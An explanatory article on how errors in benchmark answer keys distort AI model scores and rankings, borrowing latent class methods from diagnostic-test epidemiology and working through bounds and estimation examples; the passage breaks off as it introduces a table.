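# Ranking AI models when the answer key is partly wrong

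## What a benchmark score measures when the key has errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI models to compare them. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, and MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. The answer key holds a reference answer for each item or, for programming tasks, a set of tests that a correct program should pass. A grader, sometimes a few lines of code and sometimes another AI model, compares each response with the key and marks it right or wrong. A model's score is the share of items marked right, and leaderboards rank models by score.

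Mistakes in an answer key tend to stay because publishers freeze the reference answers at release, as Land and Bikel note in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), and later benchmarks copy them. A model then loses a mark for answering such an item correctly and gains one for repeating the key's mistake. The effect on a ranking can be large. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite DeepSeek-R1, which rose from third from the bottom to second place on GSM8K after researchers cleaned up the benchmark.

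### From answers to a ranking

The raw result of an evaluation is a table with one row per model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix. Its cells can hold the models' answers or only the marks, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Here is an invented matrix of answers for three models and five multiple-choice items, with the key in the top row.

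| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | B | D | A | C | B | |
| Model X | B | D | A | C | A | 4/5 |
| Model Y | B | D | C | C | B | 4/5 |
| Model Z | B | A | A | D | B | 3/5 |

A record of each model's answer to every question is more useful than a record of only its marks. Anyone who corrects the key can use the answers to re-mark every model without running it again. A mark of 0 on a four-option question doesn't show which of the three options the key counts as wrong the model chose.

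Real matrices are much larger and often incomplete. The one for SWE-bench Verified, whose items are reported problems in real software projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row is a model paired with the software that lets it act, so the score applies to the pair. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, is 72 by 1,055, with 88.8% of the cells filled because older models were tested on earlier, shorter versions of the benchmark. Much of this data is public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 270 benchmarks and 92.1 million individual responses.

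### Three reasons for a wrong mark

The simplest fault is a key error, where an item's reference answer is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a collection of elementary word problems. Someone has 14 bags with an equal number of cookies in each, 28 cookies in all, and some candies. How many bags of cookies are there? The reference answer is 2, the number of cookies per bag, instead of 14.

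Answer keys for expert-written questions also contain errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck six physics benchmarks. The answer to one question, from the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam, is the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but the reference answer is −√2. The key's author did the algebra correctly but made a mistake in the last line, where the result should have been 2 − √2.

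Other items are ambiguous because their wording allows more than one answer. In a GSM8K problem that Vendrow and colleagues found, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The task is to find how many cows are in eight of the stalls. The answer is 176 if there are twenty stalls and 192 if there are ten, and the text does not establish which number is correct. In a physics item from the audit by Ansari and colleagues, the task is to find an energy, but the item does not state which of two common conventions applies, and the results differ by a factor of four. Changing the reference answer cannot fix items like these, so they have to be rewritten or dropped. This is why Vendrow and colleagues relabelled the items with wrong answers but removed the badly written ones.

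The last fault is in the grader. Truong and colleagues describe a GSM8K item about popsicles and ice cream bars that cost seven dollars in total. The key and the responses were correct, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices in dollars and cents. Rule-based graders for algebra make similar mistakes. One gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

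An error in the answer key affects every model that answers the item, but a grader error depends on how a particular response is written. Grader errors can therefore give two models different marks for the same answer, and a reviewer who looks only at the questions and reference answers will never notice them.

Audits group and count these faults differently, which makes their error rates hard to compare. Ansari and colleagues put wrong references and ambiguous items together under "benchmark error". Vendrow and colleagues looked for the same two faults but not for grading faults. Truong and colleagues count all three, which greatly raises their error rate. They judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K items invalid, about 28 of them because of grading faults.

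### Score and true accuracy

True accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly, regardless of errors in the key or the grading. If the right answer to item 5 in the earlier invented matrix is A, Model X has all five items right, Model Y has three and Model Z has two. X and Y both score 4 out of 5, but X's true accuracy is 100% and Y's is 60%.

In one real case, physicists working with Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and excluded one. Before the repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61.0%, averaged over four attempts; afterwards it scored 87.2% with the same grader. Correcting unfair marks accounts for only part of that difference, because some repairs added assumptions that the questions had lacked, and a model may do better on a clearer question. Still, 61% was far off as a measure of the model's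 grasp of the subject.

### The same problem in medicine

Epidemiologists have long worked on this problem when evaluating diagnostic tests. They compare a new test's results with those of an established reference test, which is called a gold standard if it is always right. Pereira, Louzada and colleagues explain in *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (2012) that often there is no gold standard, or it is too invasive, risky or expensive to use on everyone.

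*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definitions of the three quantities that describe this situation. Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive for a person with the disease. Specificity is the probability that it is negative for a person without the disease. Prevalence is the share of the population that has the disease.

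*Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) uses a hypothetical example to show the effect of a faulty reference test. The example has 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people. The reference test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 100%, so it misses 400 infections and raises no false alarms. The new test is better, with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The table below counts all 2,000 people.

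| | New test positive | New test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, reference positive | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Infected, reference negative | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Uninfected, reference negative | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who trusts the reference counts 1,400 people as healthy, but the new test clears only 970 of them. Its specificity therefore appears to be 69% instead of 95%. The 380 infections that the new test caught and the reference missed all count as false alarms. The evaluator also estimates prevalence at 30% instead of 50%.

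Those figures were chosen with melioidosis in mind, a bacterial infection of Southeast Asia and northern Australia. The standard way to diagnose it is culture, which means growing the bacterium from a patient's blood or other samples. From five tests on 320 patients in Thailand, Limmathurotsakul and colleagues estimated that culture detects only about 60% of cases. One of the blood tests had a specificity of 73.1% when judged against culture, but an estimated 97.9% once they allowed for the cases culture misses.

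Errors in the reference test can also make a new test look better than it is. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this happens when the two tests tend to err on the same patients, because their shared mistakes look like agreement. Similarly, a model that reproduces the key's errors, perhaps because it saw them in training, scores higher than it should.

The vocabulary applies to benchmarks in two ways. The hidden fact can be either whether a given response is right or the right answer to the item. The second case is easiest to follow for yes/no items.

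| Medicine | Hidden fact: is this response right? | Hidden fact: what is the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | One model's response to one item | One item |
| Test result | The mark | The key's answer, or any model's answer |
| Sensitivity | Share of correct responses that get a "right" mark | Share of true "yes" items on which the source gives "yes" |
| Specificity | Share of wrong responses that get a "wrong" mark | Share of true "no" items on which the source gives "no" |
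| Prevalence | True accuracy | Share of items whose right answer is "yes" |

In the middle column, the score corresponds to the 30% that the evaluator saw, and true accuracy corresponds to the 50% that was there. This column also fits studies of AI graders. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats a grader's decision to accept or reject a response as a fallible test. One error rate is not enough to describe such a test. The smallest model in that study accepted about 88% of the responses it should have accepted, but also 79% of those it should have rejected.

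In the right-hand column, the key is one fallible source among several, though probably a good one, and the models' answers are evidence about which items the key has wrong.

### Working without a gold standard

To analyze results from several imperfect tests, analysts usually use a latent class model, which treats each patient's true condition as latent, or unobserved. They infer that condition, along with each test's error rates, from how often each combination of results occurs. For a benchmark, the unobserved condition is the right answer to each item, and analysts infer it from where the key and the models agree and disagree.

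Simple versions of the method rest on conditional independence, the assumption that among people with the same true condition, one test's mistakes are unrelated to another's. The table of 2,000 people relied on this assumption, since the new test caught 95% of the infections the reference had found and 95% of those it had missed. Keddie and colleagues give reasons to expect the assumption to fail. Severe cases are easier for every test to detect, and tests built on the same mechanism tend to fail together. Benchmarks look at least as vulnerable, because some items mislead almost everyone and many models have similar training data and designs, as Truong and colleagues observe.

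The rate at which a key and a model agree is not enough to determine how often the key is wrong. Suppose we know only that they agree on 90% of a set of yes/no items. The key could be perfect and the model right 90% of the time, or the model could be perfect and the key right 90% of the time. A million more items with the same agreement rate would not show which is true. The key's error rate is therefore not identifiable from that rate, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely. More sources of answers can help, but relaxing the assumption of conditional independence (that sources err independently given the true answer) adds unknowns. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes how the data can then contain too little information for a unique estimate.

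### The luck of the draw

Even a perfect key leaves some uncertainty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, points out that when a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, people care about the score mainly because they expect it to hold for other questions too.

A model marked "right" on 850 of 1,000 items scores 85%. A different 1,000 items of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a share p of n independently drawn items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000), or about 1.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.2 points, to either side of the score, from 82.8% to 87.2%. If someone drew many new sets of items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain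 the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such items. With 100 items the margin would be 7 points, and halving any margin takes four times as many items.

That interval describes uncertainty in the score but doesn't account for errors in the key. The melioidosis patients show how misleading this can be. Culture was positive in 119 of the 320, or 37.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.9% to 42.7%. But Limmathurotsakul and colleagues estimated that 61.6% were truly infected, almost 19 points above the top of the interval. Recruiting more patients would have narrowed the interval without correcting this error.

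Anyone who reads a leaderboard therefore needs to know whether an analyst can estimate the key's error rate, with or without a set of answers known to be right, and correct the ranking for it. They also need to know when the gap between two models is too small to mean anything, a question that comes up constantly. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a public response matrix of 180 mostly older models and 21,905 items, the models ranked fourth, fifth and sixth have average marks of 0.7862, 0.7860 and 0.7858. Even if each had answered every item, the margin of error on each average would be about half a percentage point, or about 25 times the gap between neighbours.

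Two models with overlapping margins of error may still differ detectably. If both answered the same items, comparing their results item by item can detect smaller differences than comparing two separate intervals can. But a ranking is not reliable for models whose scores differ by less than the noise floor, which is the smallest gap that chance and key errors together could not plausibly produce.

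## Working out what key errors can do to scores and ranks

A score is an average over two groups of items, those with a sound reference answer and those with a wrong one. Let e be the share of items with a wrong reference answer, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and w the share of wrongly keyed items on which the model gives the keyed answer. Leaving aside grader errors and ambiguous items,

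score = (1 − e)a + ew.

True accuracy has the same first term, but on the wrongly keyed items it counts right answers instead of keyed ones. If the model answers a share r of those items correctly, then

true accuracy = (1 − e)a + er

and subtracting one line from the other leaves

score − true accuracy = e(w − r).

Since w and r both lie between 0 and 1, a score can differ from true accuracy by at most e. If the key is wrong on 6% of items, a model that answers all of those items correctly loses 6 points, and a model that repeats all of the key's mistakes gains 6. These distortions add up when the two models are compared, so a gap between models can be off by as much as 2e, or 12 points here.

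A lead of more than 12 points on such a key is therefore real, at least for these items, but key errors could in principle explain any smaller lead. In practice the distortion is usually well below 2e, because it reaches 2e only if one model answers every wrongly keyed item correctly and the other always gives the key's wrong answer. When both models give the same answer to an item, their scores shift by the same amount and the gap does not change.

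The bounds also hold for programming tasks, where w is the share of faulty items whose tests the model's program passes. A correct program can pass a faulty test, so w and r may add up to more than 1, but each lies between 0 and 1.

### When the order survives

Key errors do little harm to a ranking if they fall evenly. Suppose every item has K options and the same chance e of a wrong reference answer. Each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to replace the right one, and the errors have no connection with the models' answers. A model is then as accurate on wrongly keyed items as on sound ones, so a and r both equal its true accuracy, T. It answers the remaining 1 − T incorrectly, and one in K − 1 of those answers happens to match the key. This makes w equal to (1 − T)/(K − 1), and the score becomes

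score = (1 − eK/(K − 1))T + e/(K − 1).

This is linear in true accuracy. With e = 6% and four options, the slope is 1 − 0.06 × 4/3 = 0.92 and the intercept is 2%.

| True accuracy | 25% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 25% | 75.6% | 84.8% | 94% |

A true lead of 10 points shrinks to 9.2, but the better model still has the higher expected score. Chance can reverse a small lead on any one set of items, as it can with a perfect key. Pure guessing scores 25% with or without key errors. The slope stays positive until e reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for four options, so even a very bad key of this kind ranks models correctly on average.

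*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) derives the same line in terms of error rates. Toner and Storkey tested it by training a neural network to read handwritten digits from data in which 36% of the labels were wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine digits. The predicted slope in this case is 0.6. The network's accuracy on the faulty and the clean labels, plotted after each round of training, followed the predicted line closely.

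The table also shows that a perfect model scores only 94%. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that 1 − e is the highest expected score any model can reach under a somewhat weaker condition: the chance of each kind of mistake may depend on the right answer but on nothing else about the item, and the right answer must remain the most likely entry in the key. A score well above this ceiling is a warning sign, because to score 97% when the key is wrong on 6% of items, a model must repeat at least half of the key's mistakes, even if it gets every other item right.

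Items without answer options are often close to the harmless case, because a model is unlikely to give the key's wrong answer by accident. If w is near zero for every model, the score is about (1 − e)a, and models rank by their accuracy on the sound items. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, may be an example. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose but the ranking stayed similar, as Digital Applied (2026) reports from Epoch AI's account.

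Other patterns of error can put the wrong model first, though they don't always do so. Toner and Storkey prove that the top scorer is certain to be the most accurate, for any set of models and any data, only if the errors are even and independent. They trained decision trees, which classify cases through a chain of simple questions, on data with 42% of the labels wrong, where each class tended to be mislabelled as one particular other class. The tree with the best score against the faulty labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best tree. When they trained a neural network on the same data, however, its score and true accuracy peaked at almost the same point in training.

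### How a worse model can come out ahead

In an invented example, 60 of 1,000 items have a wrong reference answer. Model A is right on 90% of the 940 items with correct reference answers, and Model B on 88%. On the other 60, A gives the right answer 85% of the time and the wrong reference answer 10%, while B gives the right answer 45% of the time and the wrong reference answer 50%. Both give some other wrong answer the remaining 5% of the time.

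| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the 940 sound items | 846.0 | 827.2 |
| Marks on the 60 wrongly keyed items | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| Score | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| Right answers on the 60 wrongly keyed items | 51.0 | 27.0 |
| True accuracy | 89.7% | 85.4% |

B leads by half a point on the leaderboard, although A is about 4.3 points more accurate. Most of the distortion is in A's score, which is 4.5 points too low. B's score is only 0.3 points too high, because the marks it gains from key errors slightly exceed the marks it loses to them. Someone who checked only B's score would therefore find it about right and could miss the error in the ranking.

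The reversal depends on how large e is relative to A's lead. A gains (1 − e) × 2 points over B on the sound items, and B gains e × 40 points over A on the wrongly keyed ones. These gains are equal when e is about 4.8%. If e were slightly lower, the models would appear in the right order, but A's measured lead would be far too small.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use a formula that helps to explain the difference between this example and the harmless case. They consider fallible human markers, but the algebra is the same for a fallible key. If a correct response has a chance s of getting the mark and a wrong response has a chance α, then

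score = sT + α(1 − T).

When s and α are the same for every model and s is larger, the measured score rises in a straight line with true accuracy, so the order of the models is preserved. In the example, s and α differ between models. The key credits 94.3% of A's correct responses and 5.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 96.8% and 20.6% for B. One key can therefore have different error rates for different models, and applying a single correction to all of them would not restore the order.

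### Why some models repeat the key's mistakes

The most direct cause is training on the key. A model that has memorised the whole key in the example would score 100%, though its true accuracy would be at most 94%. Benchmarks do leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark, which the company had published 18 months earlier, as increasingly contaminated.

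A model can also pick up the key's mistakes without seeing the key, if its training data come from the same faulty source. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found such a pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in the 50,000 test images, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged image. For 1,428 images, a majority agreed on a different label.

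Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image-recognition networks on those images alone, first against the original, wrong labels and then against the corrected ones. The large network NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small network ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The overall ranking hardly changed, since these images made up only 2.9% of the test set. But the researchers calculate that if the share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 would still score higher against the original labels.

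Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn the labellers' habitual mistakes from the training images, or that developers may have kept the designs that scored best on the faulty test labels. They could not tell which mattered more. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to flag images where ResNet-50 disagreed with the original label. This probably makes ResNet-50 and similar networks look better than they are when the labels are corrected.

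Finally, a weak model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. In the cookie problem described earlier, a model that divides the cookies by the bags gets the mark, and a model that reads the question carefully loses it. Here the weaker model has the higher w, as in the example of A and B, whereas on ImageNet the larger and generally better networks repeated more of the mistakes. Which model is stronger is therefore not enough to predict which one the key's errors will help.

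A classifier that shares the answer key's mistakes can score far above its true accuracy. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulates an extreme case in which the classifier is no better than a coin toss, the key is wrong on 30% of cases, and the classifier makes all of the key's mistakes too. The two agree on the 50% of cases that the classifier gets right and the 30% that both get wrong, so the classifier would score 80%.

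### Why the problem grows as models improve

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the number of errors in the key stays the same, so those errors account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong. The table below assumes that 3% of reference answers are wrong and that the model answers all of those items correctly.

| Accuracy on sound items | Items marked wrong | Share of these that are the key's fault |
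|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.4% | 13% |
| 90% | 12.7% | 24% |
| 97% | 5.9% | 51% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 76% |

If a model is wrong on 3% of sound items, errors in the key thus cause about half of its marked failures. In most of the 15 older benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, label noise accounted for more than half of model failures. On four of the 15, including GSM8K and SVAMP, the share of faulty items was larger than the error rate reported for leading models.

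What Vendrow and colleagues call "label noise" includes ambiguous items, which were much more common than wrong answers. Of 300 SVAMP items, they removed 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to only three. Counting only the wrong answers would put e at 1% and miss most of the faulty items. They also found genuine model mistakes among the remaining failures, so it would be wrong to dismiss the last few percent as noise.

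SWE-bench Verified shows the same effect at a lower score. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working programs. That is at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it failed 19.1% of the tasks. If it had failed every task known to be faulty, those tasks would make up about 86% of its failures. The real figure may be lower, since a model can pass a flawed test, particularly if it has seen the original solution in training.

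Rankings also become more fragile as models improve. Suppose again that 3% of the key is wrong, and compare two models that are right on 90% and 80% of the sound items. The better one leads by 9.7 points on those items, and the wrongly keyed items can reduce that lead by at most 3 points. If the models are instead right on 99% and 98.5% of the sound items, the lead is just under half a point. The order then reverses if the weaker model's rate of repeating the key's mistakes on the wrongly keyed items is 17 percentage points higher than the stronger one's, such as 22% against 5%. A model that already gets every sound item right can raise its score only by repeating the key's mistakes, so a developer who chooses between versions of such a model by score is selecting for agreement with those mistakes.

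### Best and worst cases

In medical statistics, *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on a new test's accuracy when the reference test's accuracy is known but it is unclear whether the two tests err on the same patients. In one example, half the reference results are positive, the reference is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and the new test agrees with 90% of the reference's positive results and 90% of its negative ones. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%, which is the measured 90% plus or minus the reference's 10% error rate.

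Obradović says a new test has a "tendency to wrongly agree" if it is more likely than not to make the same mistake when the reference is wrong. If this holds for both sick and healthy people, the top of the range falls from 100% to 90%. The score formula gives the same result. On yes/no items, a model that doesn't repeat the key's mistake must be right, so r = 1 − w. When w is at least one half, e(w − r) cannot be negative, so true accuracy cannot exceed the score.

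The scores of models A and B and the answer key's 6% error rate are not enough to determine which model is more accurate. A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 79.2% to 91.2%, and B's from 79.7% to 91.7%. The true values, 89.7% for A and 85.4% for B, lie inside these ranges, but so do values that would put B first.

The calculation can also start from a model's true accuracy and work out what an evaluator might measure. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical imaging, where language models now extract the reference labels from radiologists' reports. In its example, 30% of 10,000 patients have a disease, the labels have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the imaging model's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. If the model and the labels disagree as much as possible, the model's measured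 sensitivity is 61.8% and its measured specificity is 74.2%.

For the best case, the paper reports 81.6% and 95.2%, but these figures divide by the number of patients the imaging model classified as positive or negative. The paper's own definitions divide by the number of patients labeled positive or negative, which gives 91.2% and 89.4%. With that correction, overall agreement ranges from 70% to 90%, exactly e below and above the true 80%.

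The bound applies to whichever items go into a score, so the score for part of a benchmark can be much further off than the score for the whole. Chavoshi and colleagues also consider a perfect model and a disease that 10% of patients have. Suppose the labels have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90%. Among 10,000 patients, all 1,000 with the disease are labeled positive, but so are 900 healthy ones. The model agrees with the labels on 91% of all patients, but its measured sensitivity is only 1,000/1,900, or about 53%, because 47% of the positive labels are wrong. A benchmark that reports separate scores for small categories therefore needs a separate e for each category.

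The bounds can be tight enough to change a practical conclusion. Obradović reanalysed a trial of a widely used rapid COVID-19 test, which appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when judged against a laboratory PCR test. Suppose the PCR test gives no false positives but finds only 90 of every 100 infections. The rapid test caught 84.6% of those 90, or about 76. Few people with a negative PCR result tested positive on the rapid test, so it caught at most four of the other ten infections. Its true miss rate would therefore be between 20% and 23.9%, which is higher than the apparent 15.4%.

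That result depends on the assumed 90%. When the reference's accuracy is known only roughly, Obradović includes every value consistent with at least one plausible accuracy, which widens the range. If we know only that between 4% and 8% of the example key's answers are wrong, Model A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 77.2% to 93.2%.

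## Estimating the key's error rate from agreement alone

All the bounds so far depend on e, the share of items whose reference answer is wrong. Latent class models can estimate e from the agreement among the key and other sources, even when no item's right answer is known for certain.

These models treat the key as fallible, like every other source. Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, a review of such methods in medicine, describes the temptation to assume that one source, such as a senior clinician's diagnoses, is always right.

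### Two sources and two groups of items

Estimating error rates from agreement requires at least two sources. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two fallible tests are enough if the same people take both and come from two populations with different rates of the disease.

For a benchmark, the two tests can be the key and one model, and the two populations can be yes/no items from two subjects. Let π be the share of items in a subject whose right answer is "yes". Let Se₁ and Sp₁ be the key's sensitivity and specificity, and Se₂ and Sp₂ the model's. If the key and the model err independently given the right answer, the four possible pairs of answers have these probabilities, with the key's answer first:

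P(yes, yes) = π Se₁ Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

P(yes, no) = π Se₁(1 − Se₂) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)Sp₂

P(no, yes) = π(1 − Se₁)Se₂ + (1 − π)Sp₁(1 − Sp₂)

P(no, no) = π(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + (1 − π)Sp₁ Sp₂

The four probabilities add up to 1, so one subject gives only three free observations, too few for the five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and π). If the sensitivities and specificities stay the same, a second subject adds three more observations but only one more unknown, its own π, which makes six observations for six unknowns.

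Here are invented results for 1,000 items in each subject.

| | Both "yes" | Only the key "yes" | Only the model "yes" | Both "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 179 | 51 | 161 | 609 |
| Subject 2 | 517 | 73 | 103 | 307 |

The quantity J = Se + Sp − 1 makes the solution easier to follow. It is the rate at which a source gives "yes" when that is right, minus the rate at which it gives "yes" when that is wrong. The key has "yes" for 23% of the items in Subject 1 and 59% in Subject 2. The difference, 0.36, equals J₁(π₂ − π₁). For the model the shares are 34% and 62%, so J₂(π₂ − π₁) = 0.28.

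The next step is to compare how often both answer "yes" with how often they would do so by coincidence. In Subject 1 the excess is 0.179 − 0.23 × 0.34 = 0.1008, which equals J₁J₂π₁(1 − π₁). In Subject 2 it is 0.517 − 0.59 × 0.62 = 0.1512, which equals J₁J₂π₂(1 − π₂). Dividing both by 0.36 × 0.28 removes J₁ and J₂:

π₁(1 − π₁)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 1 and π₂(1 − π₂)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 1.5.

These equations hold when π₁ = 20% and π₂ = 60%, which gives J₁ = 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 and J₂ = 0.7. The key's sensitivity and specificity are then both 95%, while the model's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. The key is therefore wrong on 5% of the items. The model scores 80.6% against the key, but its true accuracy is 84%.

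The equations also have a mirror solution, with π₁ = 80% and π₂ = 40%, in which every "yes" and "no" is swapped and the key is wrong 95% of the time. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to assume the key is right more often than not. If the two subjects had the same share of "yes" items, the differences would be zero and the method would fail.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* (de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to two antibody tests, using 1,473 cattle from 13 districts. The commercial test had an estimated specificity of 98.6%, with a 95% interval of 97.1% to 99.8%. Its estimated sensitivity was 85.4%, but the interval ran from 65.5% to 99.1% because few of the animals were positive. Estimates can therefore be imprecise even when there are enough equations for a unique answer.

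The researchers also repeated the analysis in each of two regions to see whether the tests behaved the same way in both, and found similar results. The assumption that they behave the same way across groups is harder to defend for a benchmark's answer key, since different people may have written the reference answers for different subjects.

The groups can also be defined by the model's predictions instead of by subject. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use Hui and Walter's design to check whether a model's stated confidence is justified when all the labels come from fallible annotators. They split the items by whether the model gives "yes" a high or low probability. The two groups will usually differ in their share of true "yes" items, as the method requires. In tests that combined real and simulated data, the corrected measure stayed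 close to the one computed from clean labels. The method assumes that an annotator's error rates don't depend on the model's confidence. This assumption could easily fail if the items that make the model unsure also confuse the annotators.

### Three sources and one group

With three sources, one group of items is enough. There are eight possible patterns of "yes" and "no", which give seven free observations, and seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and π. The probability that all three answer "yes" is

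π Se₁ Se₂ Se₃ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

and the other seven patterns follow in the same way.

*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* (Bronsvoort, Toft and colleagues, 2006) applied a three-test latent class model to 1,375 cattle. An earlier study had put the sensitivity of one of the tests at only 71%, because it used a different antibody test as its gold standard. The latent class model, which left out the supposed gold standard, estimated the sensitivity at 96.9%.

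The two figures partly measure different things, because the old reference test detects antibodies from infections several years back, while the three newer tests mostly detect infections from the past 6 to 12 months. Bronsvoort and colleagues write that disease in such an analysis is in effect "whatever the tests agreed upon". Likewise, the "right answer" on a benchmark is whatever the sources tend to agree on, which may be wrong if they share a misconception.

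The three-source equations also have an exact algebraic solution. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) reduces them to a quadratic equation for π, whose two roots are the true solution and its mirror image. The paper contrasts this with majority voting, which takes the majority answer as correct and marks each source against it. Majority voting gives plausible-looking results even when they are badly wrong, but the algebraic solution sometimes gives an impossible result, such as the square root of a negative number, which proves that the sources did not err independently.

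*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) tests both methods on three sets of 1,000 items, each with 400 items in one class and 600 in the other. On artificial data with nearly independent errors, the algebraic method estimated 362 items in the smaller class and majority voting estimated 443. On a dataset about adults' personal attributes, two of the three classifiers shared many errors, and the algebraic method gave no real solution. With another trio on the same dataset, it estimated 211 items, just over half the true 400, with no sign that anything was wrong. An impossible result is therefore a useful warning, but getting a possible one does not prove that the classifiers' errors are independent.

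### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Most benchmarks have more than two options and more than three models to draw on. The standard method for such data dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene used it to rate doctors who had reviewed the same patient files. It alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating the sources' error rates:

1. Make a first guess at the right answer to each item, usually the majority answer.
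2. Use these guesses to estimate each source's error rates. For every possible right answer, calculate how often the source gives each of the options.
3. Use the error rates to work out, for each item, the probability that each option is right.
4. Return to step 2, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for step 3. The probability that option k is right is proportional to

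πₖ × θ₁(answer 1 | k) × θ₂(answer 2 | k) × …

where πₖ is the share of all items whose right answer is k, and θₘ(answer m | k) is how often source m gives the answer it gave when k is right. Multiplying the terms is legitimate only if the sources err independently. A reliable source changes the result more than an unreliable one, so one good source can outweigh two poor ones.

The algorithm can run on too little information without any sign of trouble. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to the labels that two language models gave to code comments. Two sources and one group of items are not enough for a unique solution, but the researchers set the starting values from 400 human labels and added a mild prior assumption that each model is usually right. They stopped after 100 rounds, or earlier if the fit had almost stopped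 improving.

### One accuracy per source

To apply the algorithm to a benchmark, the analyst adds the key to the response matrix as another row. The estimated error rate for that row is the estimate of e.

In its full form, the method gives every source a confusion matrix, a table of how often the source gives each answer for each right answer. With four options, each source has 12 free numbers. Most of these numbers are unnecessary for multiple-choice questions, because the letters A to D mean different things in different questions, and someone who writes a wrong reference answer has no general tendency to put C where B is right. It is usually enough to give each source a single accuracy, p, and assume that its mistakes fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong options. The full table is still useful if the options mean the same thing throughout, as "valid" and "invalid" do in a set of proofs to check.

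Suppose a key and two models answer 10,000 four-option items, with true accuracies of 94% for the key, 90% for Model A and 85% for Model B. The table shows how often each pattern of agreement would occur and what the algorithm infers about the key once it converges.

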